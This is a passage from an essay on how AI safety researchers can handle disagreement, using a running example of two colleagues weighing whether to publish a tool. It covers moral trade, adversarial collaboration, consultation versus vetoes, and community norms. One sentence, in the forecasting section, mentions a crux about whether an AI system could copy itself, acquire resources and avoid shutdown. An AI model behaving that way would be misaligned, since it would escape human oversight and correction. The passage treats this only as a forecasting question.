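Omar can be considerate without being vague. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt suspect that effective altruists should be much more honest than ordinary morality demands, for example by stating important arguments against their own views. Omar should therefore tell Ruth what is good about the tool and what would change his mind. In 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (2018), Benjamin Todd adds that critics should ask plenty of questions, consider talking in person first, and let people comment on a criticism before publishing it.

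But Ruth might prefer to hear no objection at all. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt answer that people should generally satisfy only reasonable preferences. For example, nobody has to keep completely silent in an open office because a colleague demands it. They admit that people disagree about what is reasonable. They also admit that considerateness takes time and often pays off slowly, which weakens the case for it among people who think the next few years are decisive, as many AI safety researchers do. However, Ruth's opinion of Omar could matter within weeks, so he has reason to be considerate even if he holds that view.

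Ruth also needs to know what Omar will do with the things she shows him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposes a test for this in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He judges actions by their consequences, but when he considers one, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would choose it.

Suppose Omar is tempted to forward Ruth's draft to her funder. He thinks forwarding it would do 2 units of good, and that seeing it early enough to suggest changes does 5. Ruth would never have shown him the draft if she had known he would forward it. So even though he has already read it, he should count the loss of those 5 units against forwarding it, which makes forwarding a net loss of 3 units.

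Christiano doesn't think secrecy makes much difference. If Ruth has a 5 per cent chance of finding out instead of 50 per cent, she has reason to react about ten times as strongly when she does find out, because a rarer punishment has to be harsher to deter anyone.

His test does not make people perfectly reliable. Christiano wrote that he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret. He also wrote that he gave weight to keeping promises, but that other considerations could outweigh it. In 2016 he was willing to harm someone who had wronged him while believing they would face no consequences. About six years later he was more hesitant and would mostly retaliate only against people who had agreed to penalties in advance.

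A forum post, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, suggests another weakness. People may distrust someone who is honest only because honesty has good results. Ruth might reasonably prefer a plain promise from Omar that he won't share the draft without telling her first.

### How much should Ruth give way?

Todd recommends choosing option A over option B if you think A is worth 10 and B is worth 11, but others in your community think A is worth 30 and B only 10. By your estimate you lose 1 unit, and by theirs they gain 20. They may also know something you don't, and they will be more willing to help you later. So if Ruth thinks the tool would be nearly as good without the part of the code that finds useless data, she should leave that part out. She needn't wait for Omar to offer something in return.

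Todd takes this principle from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik advises helping people with different values whenever doing so requires little sacrifice and they are not uncooperative. He imagines a fair where fans of Emacs and fans of Vi, two rival text editors, each run a booth. Each group values each of its own sign-ups at 1 and each of the other's at −½. A group can spend its time on general organising, which brings both sides 10 sign-ups each, or on its own booth, which brings it 15.

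Each group does better by working on its own booth, whatever the other does. But each gets 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 if both do that, and 20 − 10 = 10 if both help with the organising. They will probably meet at next year's fair too, so a group that helps this year has a good chance of getting help in return.

Tomasik recognises that this can go wrong. He thinks Barack Obama made repeated concessions to Republicans and got nothing back. It can also be hard to tell whether the other side has made a concession or is doing what it planned to do anyway. Tomasik would stop helping people who don't cooperate. But if Ruth mistakes Omar's criticism for hostility and stops reviewing his work, Omar may retaliate, and then neither helps the other. One remedy Todd discusses is to give people a second chance before responding in kind.

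Tomasik also says that the reasons for helping are stronger when the other side is more powerful. That is sound advice for getting help in return, but a lone dissenter has little help to give, so it gives others little reason to help her. His argument from moral uncertainty is a better reason, because she might be right even if she has few allies.

For risky actions, Todd suggests going with the median view. Say Ruth and four colleagues estimate the value of publishing at +4, +3, +1, −1 and −6. The median is +1, so she publishes. Now suppose the lowest estimate is Omar's, and he changes it to −60 because he alone knows that a company needs exactly this tool to finish a much more powerful system. The median is still +1, although the average has fallen to −10.6. Using the median stops one person from getting his way by exaggerating, but it also means that the danger only Omar knows about doesn't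 affect the result. Omar should explain his reasons before anyone settles on an estimate.

Todd also says that people should avoid actions that a significant number of others think harmful. With two out of five colleagues against her, Ruth might have to stop under that rule, but she could go ahead if she followed the median. A community that adopts his advice would have to choose between the two rules.

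### Trading concessions

Sometimes colleagues agree about what a project would do but want different things. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who value wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want less suffering in it. If the two sides compete until one wins outright, each can expect a value of 50 on average. If they instead agree to use the methods of reducing suffering that ecologists mind least, they can each get 60 for certain.

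This is a moral trade. Ord (2015) gives a more everyday example in *Moral Trade*. Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

Ruth and Omar could do something similar. Ruth mainly wants to prevent extinction, and Omar mainly fears s-risks. She agrees to test whether her tool could make AI systems more spiteful towards one another, and he agrees to document the code for safety teams. Each loses 1 by doing their own part and gains 4 from the other's, for a net gain of 3. They measure these gains and losses by their own values, so they don't need to agree on whose cause matters more.

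The trade depends on both of them keeping their promises. In each cell, Ruth's gain comes first:

| | Omar keeps his promise | Omar breaks his promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth keeps her promise | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| Ruth breaks her promise | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If two people trade only once and can't check whether the other kept the deal, each does better by cheating. Ord suggests regular checks, with both sides free to end the deal, or a deposit that anyone who cheats would lose.

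A kept promise can still be worthless. If Omar was going to document the code anyway, Ruth has paid 1 for nothing. Ord calls the trust she needs here "counterfactual trust", and thinks contracts are powerless to supply it. If q is the chance that Omar keeps his promise and would not have done the work otherwise, Ruth's expected gain is

4q − 1

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that he keeps his promise and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that he would have done the work anyway. Then q is 0.4, and her expected gain is 0.6 instead of 3. Such trades work best over short periods, between people who know each other well.

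Unequal power can also lead someone to accept a trade that leaves them worse off. Imagine that Omar's employer also pays Ruth's salary, and wants her to give up something she values at 6 in return for something she values at 4. She would normally refuse, since she would lose 2. But if she thinks that refusing would lose her the next grant, which she values at 10, she will accept, and will appear to have agreed freely. Ord measures each side's gain against what would happen with no deal, so a powerful party can make a bad offer look attractive by making refusal worse. Omar's employer could remove some of the pressure by renewing the grant before negotiating.

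A trade can also harm people who never agreed to it. If Ruth and Omar each gain 3 by promising that their whole research group will avoid a topic, a junior colleague who works on it might lose 7. Some suffering-focused writers had this complaint about the 2019 guidelines. Ord accepts that trades can harm outsiders, but thinks the benefits will outweigh the harm if people of all views take part. That may be true of society as a whole, but the junior colleague could still end up worse off. Ruth and Omar should make promises only for themselves, or ask the group first.

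Finally, trades can reward people for threatening to do harm. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a researcher could announce a reckless project to get something in return for dropping it.

People seem open to moral trade in principle. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they and a political opponent were each about to give $100 to opposite causes. The pair could instead agree to give the money to a charity they both supported. About 86 per cent accepted when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 per cent when they were for and against abortion rights. But people with stronger views were less willing, and nobody had to give any money.

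In this survey and a second one, respondents' main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side. In 2012 a real website, Repledge, tried to match Democratic and Republican donors in this way, but it never completed a trade. Ord suspects that legal problems stopped it, and Pelc blames a lack of money.

### When the disagreement is about facts

If Ruth and Omar want the same thing but disagree about what the tool would do, they have nothing to trade. They could try an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence.

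The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023. It had run a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity the year before, and wanted to know why experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed so much. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes what happened when it brought together 22 people from both camps. The "concerned" participants were all experts on AI or existential risk, and put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and put it at 0.12 per cent.

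The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted questions that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected that resolving one of the best short-term cruxes would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between them, so most of their disagreement didn't come from different expectations about the next few years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted very strong evidence before they would expect extinction within the century.

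The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. They estimated the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) called the sceptics' long-term worry one of the project's most thought-provoking results. Someone who saw only the figures for 2100 might have assumed the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

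The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often such discussions fail. It also took place within weeks of GPT-4's release, and the same people might give very different answers now. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the work as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration, but it reports the same project, so it isn't a second test.

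Ruth and Omar could answer much of their question in a month by measuring how much the tool lowers the cost of training a model. They each choose an engineer, and ask the two engineers to use the tool to train a small model as cheaply as possible. Beforehand, Ruth says she will hold back the code if the tool cuts the cost by more than 10 per cent, and Omar says he will drop his objection if it saves less than 2. A result of 6 per cent would leave them both unconvinced, but it would show that Omar's concern has some basis, and they would then be arguing about whether 6 per cent matters.

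### Who has the last word?

If they still disagree, somebody has to decide. Ruth could be completely free to publish, any colleague could have a veto, or she could be required to consult her colleagues and then decide for herself.

In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, where a project is worth −1 or +1, a researcher who decides alone makes the wrong choice 16 per cent of the time. If five people each have a veto, they block a good project 58 per cent of the time.

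With consultation, Ruth hears four other estimates before she decides. Say she is stubborn and gives her own estimate as much weight as the other four together. The spread of her error then falls from 1 to

√(0.5² + 4 × 0.125²) = 0.56

and she makes the wrong choice only about 4 per cent of the time, whether the tool is harmful or good. Most of the benefit comes from hearing independent opinions, and she can have it without giving up the decision. If everybody's errors have a correlation of one half, the figure rises to 11 per cent, so at least one of the people she asks should come from outside her circle.

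She could send colleagues the draft and give them two weeks to reply. She would answer each serious objection and publish the main ones with the tool, leaving out any dangerous details. Omar could still criticise her in public or refuse to help, but he would not secretly ask a funder to stop her after telling her the choice was hers.

Consultation works less well for people who overrate their own inventions. If Ruth overrates her tool by 1 unit on average, she will publish a harmful tool half the time when she decides alone, and 19 per cent of the time after consulting. A panel of three people with no stake in the tool, deciding by majority, would publish it 7 per cent of the time. They would also block a tool 7 per cent of the time if it were as beneficial as the first was harmful. Whether the panel is worth the trouble depends on how bad a mistake would be.

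Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that publishing does 10 units of good, and a 20 per cent chance that it does harm. She could also test the tool for three months first, at a cost of 1, and publish only if it looks safe. If she never publishes, the result is 0. The expected values are:

| Situation | Publish now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 20, and nobody can undo publication | 4 | 7 |
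| She can withdraw access, which limits the harm to 2 | 7.6 | 7 |
| Harm of 200, and nobody can undo publication | −32 | 7 |
| The same, but the test misses half of the dangerous cases | −32 | −13 |

If Ruth can withdraw the tool, for example by letting people use it on her own server without downloading the code, she should go ahead, because she would lose more by waiting than she would gain. If she can't withdraw it, she should test first, even when the possible harm is moderate. When the harm could be enormous and the test is poor, she should not publish.

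The quality of the evidence affects Omar's side too. He might put the chance of harm at 60 per cent instead of 20. In the situation in the first row, he would expect publishing now to be worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8

and testing first to be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. He and Ruth disagree about whether to publish today, but both prefer to test first. They can agree on that without settling who is right about the odds. If Omar can't describe any way the tool could do harm, or any test that would change his mind, Ruth has little reason to wait for him.

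For most research, then, it is enough to require the researcher to consult colleagues and leave the final decision to her. Taking that decision away from her makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and permanent and the available tests are weak. Even then, a small independent panel is better than giving every colleague a veto. The panel should have to give reasons and set a date for reconsidering its decision, as under Navaie's code.

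### Rules that people make for themselves

No one can impose such a procedure on the whole AI safety community, so its members would have to agree on one. *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* compares the problem to a shared supply of clean water. Each person finds it convenient to dump a little rubbish in it, but if everyone does, they ruin the water. Trust among researchers is a similar resource. One leaked draft does limited damage, but if people leak drafts often, nobody will share them.

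Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied how herders, fishers and farmers look after resources that any of them could overuse. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. It was fair and easy to check. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described eight principles behind arrangements that had lasted. An informal research community could meet some of them:

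| Ostrom's principle | Could AI safety researchers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Hardly: anyone can publish a method, and AI companies can use it |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes: an essay can have lighter rules than working code |
| People who must follow the rules can help change them | Yes, if junior researchers have a say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly: papers are public, but what companies do with them often isn't |
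| Graduated sanctions, mild at first | Yes |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Yes: colleagues could name a mediator in advance |
| Outside authorities let people make their own rules | Mostly, though employers or competition law may interfere |
| Local rules fit within larger ones | Partly: a laboratory, the field and governments could each handle different risks |

The first row describes the most serious problem. Törbel's villagers could count one another's cows, and an overgrazed meadow can recover, but Ruth can't keep a published tool within the community or take it back. Ostrom's principles are therefore better suited to protecting trust among researchers than to controlling dangerous methods, which probably need binding rules for companies as well.

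People break rules more readily when others impose them, so it matters that researchers have a say in the rules. A group of twenty could agree on how much notice to give before publishing, who sits on the panel, and which kinds of work never need its approval. They could try the rules for six months and then change them. Anyone who joined later would at least know what they were agreeing to.

Graduated sanctions would improve on the usual informal punishment, where a person's reputation can collapse after one rumour. Todd warns that rumours can spread as information cascades, like the announcements about the marbles, and suggests asking people what they saw for themselves. He also discusses forgiving a minor first offence, withholding help for a month after the second, and doubling that period with each further offence.

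If Omar leaked Ruth's draft, a colleague might first speak to him privately. If he did it again, the group could stop showing him unpublished code for a month, and then for two. These penalties would be for breaking an agreement. Omar would not be penalized for saying the tool was dangerous, nor would Ruth for publishing it after following the agreed steps.
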